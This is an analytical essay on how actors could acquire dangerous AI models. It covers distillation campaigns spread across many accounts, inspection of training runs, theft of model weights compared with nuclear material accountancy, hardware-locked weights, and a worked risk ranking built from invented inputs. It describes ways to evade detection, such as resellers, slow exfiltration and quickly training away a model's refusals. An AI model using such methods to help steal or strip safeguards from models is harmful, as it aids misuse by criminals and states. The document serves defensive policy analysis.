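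The developer whose model supplies the answers can detect distillation. A single customer asking for millions of answers would be easy to spot, so the campaigns spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each account was used.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
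| Z.ai, over ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Plenty of ordinary customers send 13 messages a day, and a limit on each account's use would have missed the last two campaigns. Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, so its requests would also have looked normal.

Developers therefore look for connections between accounts. In its February post, Anthropic describes shared payment methods, matching timing, and variations of one request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and they want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make the answers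 less useful for training a model, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

Resellers make connections harder to find. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. An actor that buys such records doesn't need an account. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a developer that finds the accounts may struggle to tell who is using them.

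Anthropic has tightened its defences since the summer. It can demand proof of identity, and it now charges for requests even when the model detects distillation and refuses to answer. Hindustan Times reports that the company credits these measures with cutting the amount harvested by 90 to 99 per cent so far, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Cuts of that size would reduce 190 million exchanges to between 2 and 19 million. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to triple a small model's score on a mathematics test, so the remainder could still be plenty for an actor that wants one narrow skill, and the company can't measure campaigns it doesn't detect.

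### Can inspectors verify training runs?

Governments might try to prevent independent training by agreeing to limit it and checking one another's compliance. Barnett describes one such regime, based on a 2025 draft agreement. States would ban training runs above a set number of operations and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that only those data centres received them. They would also let other states verify all of this. Running existing models would remain legal as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

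Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run inside a monitored data centre if monitoring equipment there could distinguish training from ordinary use. They could also notice chips missing from an inventory, as nuclear inspectors notice missing fuel. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could show each other everything their chips were running. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and invite rivals to confirm it, but they would then lose the economic benefit of using them.

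The regime would be weakest outside the monitored buildings. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and a state that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand. Military data centres are a problem even when they contain nothing forbidden, because a state may refuse to let rivals inspect them and then cannot prove that it is complying.

Cheaper training would also erode the limit over time. Suppose that a dangerous model takes N chips to train today and that the agreement leaves clusters of up to M chips unmonitored. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, an unmonitored cluster will be able to train the model after

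t = ln(N/M) / ln r

years. With N at 29,000 and M at 100, that is 5.2 years at the threefold rate and 3.2 at the sixfold rate. An actor willing to train for a year instead of 100 days needs fewer chips at once, and the times shorten to 4.0 and 2.4 years.

Cutting the unmonitored limit to ten chips would delay an actor by another 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, but inspectors would then have to check far more universities and small companies. An actor could cancel the gain by linking ten small clusters over the internet, if methods for spreading training over many sites became good enough. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training creates, and using intelligence agencies to find the rest. He acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

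The only lasting remedy within this scheme is to slow the fall in cost. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restricting research into more efficient training, which states might enforce by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and the restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Governments would also be asking scientists to stop work that makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools as well as for criminals.

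An actor can use distillation to get past such a regime without waiting for training to require less compute. In the earlier example, distillation took 33 chips, well under a monitoring threshold of 100. Inspectors might notice the training of a base model, but an actor that downloads one doesn't need to train it. The developer whose model supplied the answers and any reseller that handled them would be best placed to notice the distillation.

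## What changes when the thing being guarded can be copied?

A secret training run uses chips and electricity that inspectors can look for, but stealing a copy of an existing model leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on noticing that material is missing, so many of their methods would work less well for AI models.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Plant operators divide each site into areas where they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At the end of a period, often a year, they calculate

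material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the records, and the closing stock is the amount staff measure. Additions include plutonium that forms in a reactor, and removals include shipments, waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a store begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and measures 512 kg at the end. Then 500 + 300 − 280 − 512 = 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity.

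If the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be exactly zero. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), a study of fusion power plants, notes that inspectors can check ordinary reactors about once a year because solid fuel is quick to count. Plants that process powders and liquids need frequent or continuous inspection. Some material sticks to their pipes and filters, and no measurement is exact, so a small discrepancy is normal.

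The IAEA expects this measurement error to have a standard deviation of 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which is 8 kg for a plant that handles 800 kg a year. If inspectors investigated only discrepancies above 13 kg, measurement error alone would cause a false alarm about one year in 20. But a diversion of 8 kg would trigger an investigation only about a quarter of the time. Accountancy can therefore miss a theft at a large plant, which is one reason the agency also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

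### A theft that leaves no gap

Suppose an AI developer begins the year with ten copies of a model, makes two more, deletes one and counts eleven at the end. The number of copies unaccounted for is 10 + 2 − 1 − 11 = 0, and it would still be zero if an intruder had copied the weights in June. More precise measurement would help the reprocessing plant but not the developer, because none of the developer's copies is missing.

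The calculation can reveal an extra copy inside the area being counted, but not one on somebody else's machine. If an employee left an unauthorised copy on a company server, a thorough search would find twelve copies instead of eleven, and the result would be −1. Nuclear accountants call a negative result a gain. Developers have good reason to look for such copies, since each one gives a thief another place to steal the weights from.

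Copying leaves the original file in place, so the holder has to detect the act of copying. A missing fuel assembly is still missing at the next inspection, so an inspector who overlooks it gets another chance. If each count independently has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the loss, the thief has a 12.5 per cent chance of getting past three counts. A holder of weights depends on access logs and traffic records made during the theft. If it didn't keep them, or the intruder altered them, examining the original file later won't reveal the theft. An informant might still report it, or the model might turn up online, but the holder can't rely on either.

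Slow thefts also look different. The IAEA calls a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period "protracted diversion". Someone who took 700 grams of plutonium a month would have 8.4 kg after a year. Each removal might be too small to notice, but accountancy is designed to catch the total, and the agency can also add up discrepancies over several periods.

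The closest equivalent for weights is a thief who sends out one large file in small pieces. Limits on outbound data are meant to slow this down. Copying doesn't reduce the holder's stock, so the holder has to keep a running total of the data that leaves. A gigabyte a day to one destination might look ordinary, but it would add up to 365 gigabytes in a year.

Interrupting a slow theft can help more with weights than with plutonium. A thief with 4 kg of plutonium can combine it with 4 kg from another plant, but half of a weights file is unlikely to work by itself, and the other half has to come from the same model or a closely related one. If the developer switches to a separately trained model and deletes every copy of the old one, the thief may be left with a useless fragment. Switching to a lightly fine-tuned version would protect less because most of its weights might be nearly unchanged.

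Once a thief has the whole weights file, recovering it doesn't undo the loss, because police can't tell whether the thief made another copy. If they seize stolen plutonium, they can compare its mass with the amount missing to work out whether they have all of it. The developer also can't cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password.

The developer still has the model, though, and can use it to find out what the thief can now do. For cyberattacks, the developer can also use it to look for vulnerable software and fix it first.

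### One leak can supply everyone

If one group uses a quantity of plutonium in a weapon, no other group can use it, but a thief who steals model weights can give them to any number of people and keep a copy. Analysts therefore can't separately assess each actor's chances of obtaining the weights.

For example, suppose a well-resourced state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model, while a criminal group has a 1 per cent chance of stealing it directly. If the state succeeds, there is a 50 per cent chance that its copy reaches the group through a sale, a gift or a second theft. The group's chance of getting the weights is then

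1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.109

or about 11 per cent. Most of that comes from the state's ability to break in, so an analyst who looked only at the group's own skills would put the risk far too low. If the first thief publishes the weights, the shortest path for one actor becomes the shortest path for all of them, with a download as the only extra step.

A state that steals a model to gain an advantage has good reason to keep it from others, but it then has to protect the weights, just as the developer had to. A criminal group is more likely to sell copies, even though every buyer could become a competing seller.

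Deterrence also weakens after the first theft. The thief risks detection and punishment, but someone who later downloads the model from a public site takes very little risk.

### The risk from many holders

Every organisation with a full copy is a possible source of a leak. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of leaking the weights in a year, each one avoids a leak with probability 1 − p. The chance of at least one leak is

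1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over five years the exponent becomes 5n. The table shows the results for p = 2 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99% |

To keep the combined five-year risk from ten holders to 5 per cent, each holder's annual risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the figure in the table.

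A single weak holder can account for most of the risk. If nine holders each have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of the weights in a year and the tenth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 14 per cent. Making the nine careful holders perfectly secure would only reduce this to 10 per cent, whereas bringing the weak holder up to their standard would reduce it to about 5 per cent.

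The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but holders often use the same cloud companies, chips and open-source software. Gekker and colleagues list supply-chain compromise among the threats that frontier developers share. They also warn that when one organisation discovers a failure or an attack, the others often don't hear about it until it happens again.

Shared suppliers can make the chance of at least one leak smaller. Suppose each of the ten holders still has roughly a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, but half of that comes from a common supplier whose failure would expose them all. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for independent holders. Leaks happen in fewer years, but several can happen at once. This is an improvement if all ten hold the same model, because the first leak does most of the damage,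 but if they hold ten different models, one failure at the supplier could release all of them.

A shared supplier probably adds to the risk each holder already has. If ten holders each have an independent 2 per cent risk, a 1 per cent chance of a common failure raises the chance of at least one failure slightly, from about 18 to 19 per cent. Attackers may also put more effort into a supplier that gives them access to all ten.

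The five-year figures depend on how certain analysts are about p. If they think p is equally likely to be 4 per cent or almost zero for all holders, the average is still 2 per cent, but the five-year risk from ten holders falls from 64 to about 43 per cent.

### How soon can a thief use the weights?

When the IAEA estimates conversion times for nuclear material, which run from about a week to a year, it assumes that the state already has working plants. For a fair comparison, we should assume that a thief already has suitable chips and working code.

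A 1.4-terabyte file takes about 19 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Loading it onto the chips takes a little longer. Training away the model's refusals can take minutes, though a very large model might take longer. A well-prepared thief could plausibly be using the model the same day.

If a thief can copy the weights in less than a day, weekly or monthly checks are no use, and the holder needs alarms that can stop the copying in progress. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* warns that governments typically respond too slowly even when a state needs weeks or months to produce enough material for a weapon.

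Once the model is running, the actor may still have work to do, depending on the kind of attack. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself could begin immediately. A biological attack would still require laboratory work, so authorities who learned of the theft might have months to warn laboratories and suppliers.

The fusion study says that very few technical barriers to a nuclear weapon remain once a state has the fissile material. Someone planning a biological attack probably has much more of the work left to do after obtaining the weights.

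### The A. Q. Khan network

Nuclear knowledge has been copied too. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later supplied designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The original owners kept their drawings, and Pakistan could sell copies without giving up its own.

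But the buyers still had to produce the material, which required uranium, thousands of precisely made parts and people who could keep the centrifuges running. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched enough uranium for a weapon. Earlier that year, other governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which they could not have done with a design sent electronically.

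This is why inspectors concentrate on material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes the production of fissile material as both a constraint on would-be proliferators and a warning sign to others. It also warns that AI may make it easier to acquire tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written designs leave out, but a state with better know-how would still need the material.

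The closest AI equivalent to Khan's drawings is a stolen training method. A thief who has only the method must still gather chips and data and train a model, and somebody may notice. Stolen weights are the result of that work, so a thief who has them can skip the stage that gave governments time to respond to Khan's customers. The only scarce physical resource this thief needs is the hardware to run the model.

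### How far do chips limit a thief?

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running each copy of a large model takes many chips. Kimi K3 needs 18 data-centre chips per copy, so someone with 100 chips could run five copies, and someone with the 5,300 chips that one smuggling network moved could run 294. Each running copy can serve many users at once, so even five could do a lot of work.

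The need for computing power limits some attacks more than others. Someone who wants help with one laboratory problem may need only a few answers, and a thousand extra copies would add little. An attack on many computer networks takes more computation. AISI estimates that a long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so one attempt against each of 10,000 organisations would cost $460,000, which a large criminal group might be able to pay. A government that wanted thousands of copies to do research around the clock would be much more constrained.

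The AISI estimate assumes that the attacker can buy computing time. A thief might hesitate to load a famous stolen model onto a cloud company's machines, where staff could recognise it or notice the attacks. The thief could use its own chips, but would have to buy and house them. The need for hardware therefore gives investigators another chance to find the thief, even when it doesn't stop the attack.

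That obstacle will probably shrink as chips and methods improve. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, and that society should use the delay to prepare.

A stolen model can become less useful as defenses improve. A two-year-old model may be of little use for breaking into networks that defenders have since checked with a better one. But software that nobody updates remains vulnerable, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen two years ago can still do so. The thief can also improve an old model with better tools or further training.

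### Could developers lock weights to particular machines?

A developer could encrypt the weights before distributing them, so that only approved chips can run the model. A chip receives the key after proving that it is genuine and running approved software, then decrypts the weights inside a protected area. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but it is useless without the key.

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a system of this kind for devices outside data centres. Its designers assume that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model, so they keep the key where only the protected part of the processor can read it.

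*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares this kind of encryption with two ways of tying weights more closely to hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences that identify each chip. An early proposal, *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023), derives the key from these differences, so a file encrypted for one device won't open on another.

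The other way is to build the weights permanently into the chip. A company called Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, at about 17,000 tokens a second per user, or roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip. The owner can't update the weights, and a thief who takes a chip gets a working model. But the thief has only one copy, and the owner can see that the chip is missing.

If such locks were reliable, accountancy would work again, because inspectors could check the number of approved chips against the records and detect a missing one.

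Encryption is still far from a complete safeguard against copying. It does not protect the unencrypted weights that a developer uses in training, or models that anyone can already download. Jain and colleagues point out that weights in a chip's memory also remain exposed to some attacks. An attacker who extracts the decrypted weights from one machine can run them on any suitable hardware and share them, so one breach can supply many other actors.

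Encryption also gives an attacker something much smaller to steal, the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of a terabyte file for years would not delay the theft of the key. Someone who already has a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it. Holders therefore have to keep keys inside hardware that does not allow them to be exported.

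Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, a secure weight module. It would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system for an attacker to exploit. They think a complete module is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing resistance to physical attacks by the most capable states could alone take 18 months to four years. They also leave open who should hold the keys. A user could still distil the model from its answers without access to the weights.

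Better locks might also encourage developers to put their models in more places. Gekker and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a company could run a closed model on a customer's servers without giving up control of the weights. But if locks cut the annual chance of a leak at each site from 2 to 0.2 per cent and the developer expanded from 10 sites to 100, the chance of at least one leak would stay at about 18 per cent a year.

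## How can the routes be ranked, and where should effort go?

Better security for weights, tests before publication and checks on customers each obstruct only some routes. Governments and developers with limited budgets have to choose among these measures. The formula that Listner and colleagues use for nuclear paths can, with one addition, rank the routes to an AI model.

### Describing the actor

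The routes can be ranked only for a particular actor and a particular weapon. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says that developers often leave the attacker vague when they test for dangerous abilities, so two tests may assume quite different attackers. Zhang recommends specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

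The actor in this example is a hypothetical, well-funded criminal group of ten experienced hackers who have worked together before. They rent servers under false names, can spend $5 million and want results within a year. They know a lot about computer networks and nothing about biology, and they want a model that can carry out a destructive attack on a defended corporate network.

### A worked ranking

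As in the nuclear formula, *d* is the value of completing a path (1 for the easiest), β is the chance of going undetected and *b* is the penalty for getting caught. Plutonium metal is always usable in a weapon, but a model may turn out to be too weak for the job. The AI version therefore needs one more factor, *q*, the chance that the model is above the capability threshold:

payoff = qdβ − b(1 − β)

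Every route ends with the same step, in which the group gets hardware and makes the model do what the group wants. Let that step have a weight of 1 and *b* be 0.5, so the group loses half as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding on the easiest route. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Route | Weight of first step | Path length | *d* | *q* | β | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
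| Download a published model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Get a leaked copy | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Steal closed weights | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.19 |
| Distil a stronger model | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| Train a model | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.40 |

For the leaked copy, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26. On these numbers, the group should look for a leaked copy first, download a model if that fails, and ignore the other three routes.

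*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* is a precedent for working with made-up inputs. It puts the world's ability to detect secret weapons programmes at 50 on an abstract scale and the ability to hide them at 20, then examines how the gap might change. It offers the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and this ranking has the same purpose.

### The leaked copy depends on somebody else

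The top route is open only if another actor has already stolen or leaked the weights. If the chance that a copy is circulating is *s*, and the group loses nothing by looking and finding none, the route is worth 0.26*s*. It ranks above the published model only when *s* is above about 0.63.

The group has a negative payoff from stealing the weights itself, but a theft by a foreign government could open the best route on the list to it. A developer therefore can't base its security on the threat from this group alone.

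The group can also combine routes. It could download a published model first, try it, and look for a leaked copy only if the download proved too weak. If a leaked copy is available, that plan is worth

0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26) − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.36

which is more than either route alone. Downloading costs so little that nearly any actor would start there.

### When published models improve

If open developers catch up and *q* for a published model rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the payoff of downloading it rises from 0.17 to about 0.74, nearly three times the payoff of the leaked copy.

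Since the download itself gives nothing away, inspectors have to catch the group at the last step, when it assembles hardware or prepares the attack. All five routes share that step, and rearranging the formula shows what follows:

payoff = β(qd + b) − b

Better detection at a shared step multiplies every route's β by the same fraction, which lowers all the payoffs but can't change their order. The table shows the effect of halving β on every route.

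| Route | Payoff with β halved, published *q* = 0.2 | Payoff with β halved, published *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Download a published model | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Get a leaked copy | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Steal closed weights | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Distil a stronger model | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Train a model | −0.45 | −0.45 |

This much policing deters the group from all five routes while published models are weak. Once published models are strong, it still deters the group from four routes, but the group can download a published model instead. To deter the download as well, the authorities would need a better than 61 per cent chance of catching the group at the last step.

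### How fragile is the ranking?

The ranking depends too much on the difficulty weights given to the steps. The last step is the same on every route, so its weight shouldn't affect which route comes first, but it does. If that weight falls from 1 to 0.33, the leaked copy's payoff drops to 0.08 and the published model ranks first. If it rises to 2, theft overtakes distillation. If it is zero, the published route has no length and the formula fails. These shifts come from defining *d* as a ratio of path lengths, so analysts shouldn't rely much on small differences between payoffs.

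The formula also assumes that any group that isn't caught succeeds. But a break-in can fail unnoticed, and the formula allows for this only through the lower *d* for difficult routes. It therefore probably overstates how promising theft is for a group facing a well-defended developer.

The penalty may also do little to deter criminals who work from countries that won't arrest them, or members of an extremist group who expect to die. The next table gives the value of *b* at which each route stops being worth trying, with the other inputs unchanged.

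| Route | Penalty at which the payoff reaches zero |
|---|---|
| Download a published model | 3.8 |
| Get a leaked copy | 1.8 |
| Steal closed weights | 0.18 |
| Distil a stronger model | 0.13 |
| Train a model | 0.006 |

A group with a *b* of 0.1 would find theft and distillation worthwhile. A group with no fear of punishment would find every route worthwhile, so detecting that group's attack helps only if there is still time to stop it.

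States raise a different problem, because the nuclear model compares every path with compliance, and a state that has made no commitments on AI has nothing to comply with. If it trains a model in its own data centre, the chance of detection is set to zero, as it is for permitted activities in the arms control model of Allen and colleagues. Its payoff is then *qd*, which is never negative. For a state with plenty of chips, training might have a weight of 1 and a *q* of 0.8. The payoff would be 0.40, compared with −0.40 for the criminal group, so the two rankings would lead to very different spending.

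### The trouble with *q*

The result for published models depends almost entirely on *q*, and experts have misjudged the evidence behind it in both directions.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but about 5 per cent did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had a median of 16 per cent. All three groups guessed far too high, though the samples were small, so the order of the groups could be partly luck.

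An earlier survey erred the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Together, the surveys suggest that experts underestimated how well models would do on written tests and overestimated how much that ability would help a beginner in the lab. If an analyst had asked the same people for *q*, their estimates could have been too low or too high, depending on how the question defined success.

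Developers can't settle the matter by testing, either. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, but that admission is compatible with a *q* of 0.05 or 0.5.

A good test can still be very valuable. Suppose that 80 per cent of models above the threshold would pass it, and 10 per cent of those below would pass by a shortcut. If *q* for a published model starts at 0.2, a pass raises it to 0.67 and a fail lowers it to 0.05. The payoff of downloading becomes 0.61 after a pass and 0.025 after a fail. No other piece of information in the example changes a payoff that much. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert belief and updating it in this way as new evaluations come in.

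### Ranges instead of single numbers

The value of β for theft is uncertain, so an analyst would give a range rather than 0.4, and the payoff would then be a range too. The following ranges are also invented, with *d* and *b* held fixed.

| Route | *q* | β | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a published model | 0.05–0.6 | 0.8–0.99 | −0.06 to 0.59 |
| Get a leaked copy | 0.7–1 | 0.5–0.9 | −0.08 to 0.40 |
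| Steal closed weights | 0.7–1 | 0.1–0.7 | −0.43 to 0.06 |
| Distil a stronger model | 0.1–0.7 | 0.2–0.8 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Train a model | 0.02–0.4 | 0.05–0.5 | −0.47 to −0.20 |

Only one conclusion survives without qualification, that this group shouldn't train its own model. The other four ranges overlap.

A Monte Carlo simulation can use such ranges to estimate how often each route wins. It draws a random value for each input, calculates the payoffs, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the published model beats the leaked copy in about two-thirds of runs, although the single-number ranking put the leaked copy higher. This is because the range for the published model's *q* extends much further above the original guess of 0.2 than below it.

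Analysts usually get the ranges by questioning experts in a structured way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for each input. The experts then discuss their differences and estimate again, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked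 for implausible answers.

In the exercise, the human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting figure without it, perhaps because they had overlooked the starting figure. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually give wide ranges, but some didn't. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

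Their models also leave out acquisition, the subject of this ranking. They assume that attackers can get a capable AI model and cover only what happens next. An acquisition path analysis could supply the missing factor, the share of would-be attackers who obtain one.

Other published work estimates the harm directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, with high uncertainty. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the British intelligence services' standard phrases instead of single figures. These phrases, such as "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", each stand for an agreed range of probabilities. Such ranges seem about as precise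 as the evidence on most AI routes allows.

The inputs are correlated, whatever form they take. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current risk models assume independence without good reason. This ranking has ten inputs, a *q* and a β for each route. The leaked copy and the stolen copy could be the same model, in which case a simulation that drew a high *q* for one and a low *q* for the other would describe an impossible world. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies explicitly but require experts to estimate many more numbers.

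### Turning the ranking into objectives

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) distinguish the technical objective of nuclear inspections from the purpose of the safeguards agreement behind them. Keeping dangerous models away from criminals is a purpose, but a technical objective has to specify something that a person with the right access could notice.

For each route, the last two columns of the table show the chance of catching the group, taken from the first set of invented inputs, and the chance that would make the payoff zero.

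| Route | Technical objective | Chance of detection now | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a published model | Establish before release whether a capable user could bring the model above the threshold | 5% | 29% |
| Get a leaked copy | Detect a closed model on offer or running outside its known holders | 20% | 47% |
| Steal closed weights | Detect the copying of weights while it is still going on | 60% | 35% |
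| Distil a stronger model | Detect coordinated collection of answers across accounts and resellers | 50% | 21% |
| Train a model | Detect a large training run by an undeclared developer | 80% | 5% |

Unlike the others, the first objective concerns the developer's decision rather than the group's behaviour. If the model tests above the threshold, the developer can withhold the weights and keep the route closed. If the developer publishes them anyway, the figure in the last column rises from 29 to 61 per cent.

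The shared last step needs its own objective, which is to detect the group while it gathers hardware or rehearses the attack. For biological weapons, a similar check comes even later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies kept the weights closed and stopped users from bypassing protections, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. These figures are opinions, but they fit the arithmetic above. A check after acquisition works on every route, and it is sufficient once the easiest route is closed.

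Cutting back on defences against theft, distillation and training would be a mistake, even though defenders already do more than enough against all three on these numbers. The leaked copy comes from theft by others. Distillation can raise the capability of the next published model, as American officials believe it has done. A state would have quite different figures for training. An analyst would have to repeat the ranking for several actors and then favour the objectives that matter to more than one of them. Protecting weights and testing before release would probably rank high in most of these rankings.

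Objectives also need deadlines. Allen and colleagues say that detection has to come before the violation damages anyone's security. Theft therefore has to be detected during the copying, since a thief could be running the model the same day, and training has to be detected within the weeks or months that the run takes. When Allen and colleagues tried path analysis on arms control, nobody had yet agreed on any inspection methods, which is roughly where AI is now. They couldn't calculate detection probabilities, but they still found the method useful for showing where inspection would help most and what new instruments would have to do.

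### Who has the information?

An objective is useful only if somebody can see the relevant step. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the IAEA's information into three streams: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, trade data and satellite images. Analysts check each stream against the others. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency can ask for a special inspection with wider access than usual if a state's answers don't make sense. The IAEA's Board of Governors can also refer a state to the UN Security Council.

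The most useful source of information depends on the step. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues find that verified declarations are by far the best source on diversion of nuclear material from a known plant. Public information matters most for secret plants and imports, but it is also least reliable there because a state can suppress publications, invent cover stories and buy through intermediaries.

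For AI, the first stream comes mainly from the developers. They publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and some also report on misuse. Outsiders learned of the distillation campaigns this way. But developers decide what to publish, and they can't report a theft they haven't noticed.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish the thresholds at which they would take stronger precautions. Outsiders can read the thresholds and complain if a company changes or ignores them, but the commitments give nobody the right to inspect the tests, the access logs or the weights.

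The European Union comes closest to having inspection powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. This could help a great deal with *q*, because officials wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own tests. The Act's code of practice also asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. However, these powers apply only to developers that supply the European market, so they don't cover criminal groups or foreign developers that stay out of Europe. Jackson and colleagues add that the code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, so two companies could comply with very different analyses.

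American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also requires published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. These laws let the public compare what a company promised with what it later admits. They are weaker on theft. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, which is far too late for the objective in the table. Where a state also requires an independent audit, the auditor can compare the published framework with the company's internal records, though the public would still see only a summary.

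| Source | What it lets an outsider see | Objective it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Test results and misuse that the company chooses to describe | Distillation |
| Voluntary commitments | Thresholds and promised precautions | Testing before release, if the company keeps its word |
| EU powers | For officials, documents and direct tests of a model | Testing before release; theft |
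| US state laws | For the public, frameworks and risk assessments; for officials, incident reports | Theft, often after the fact |

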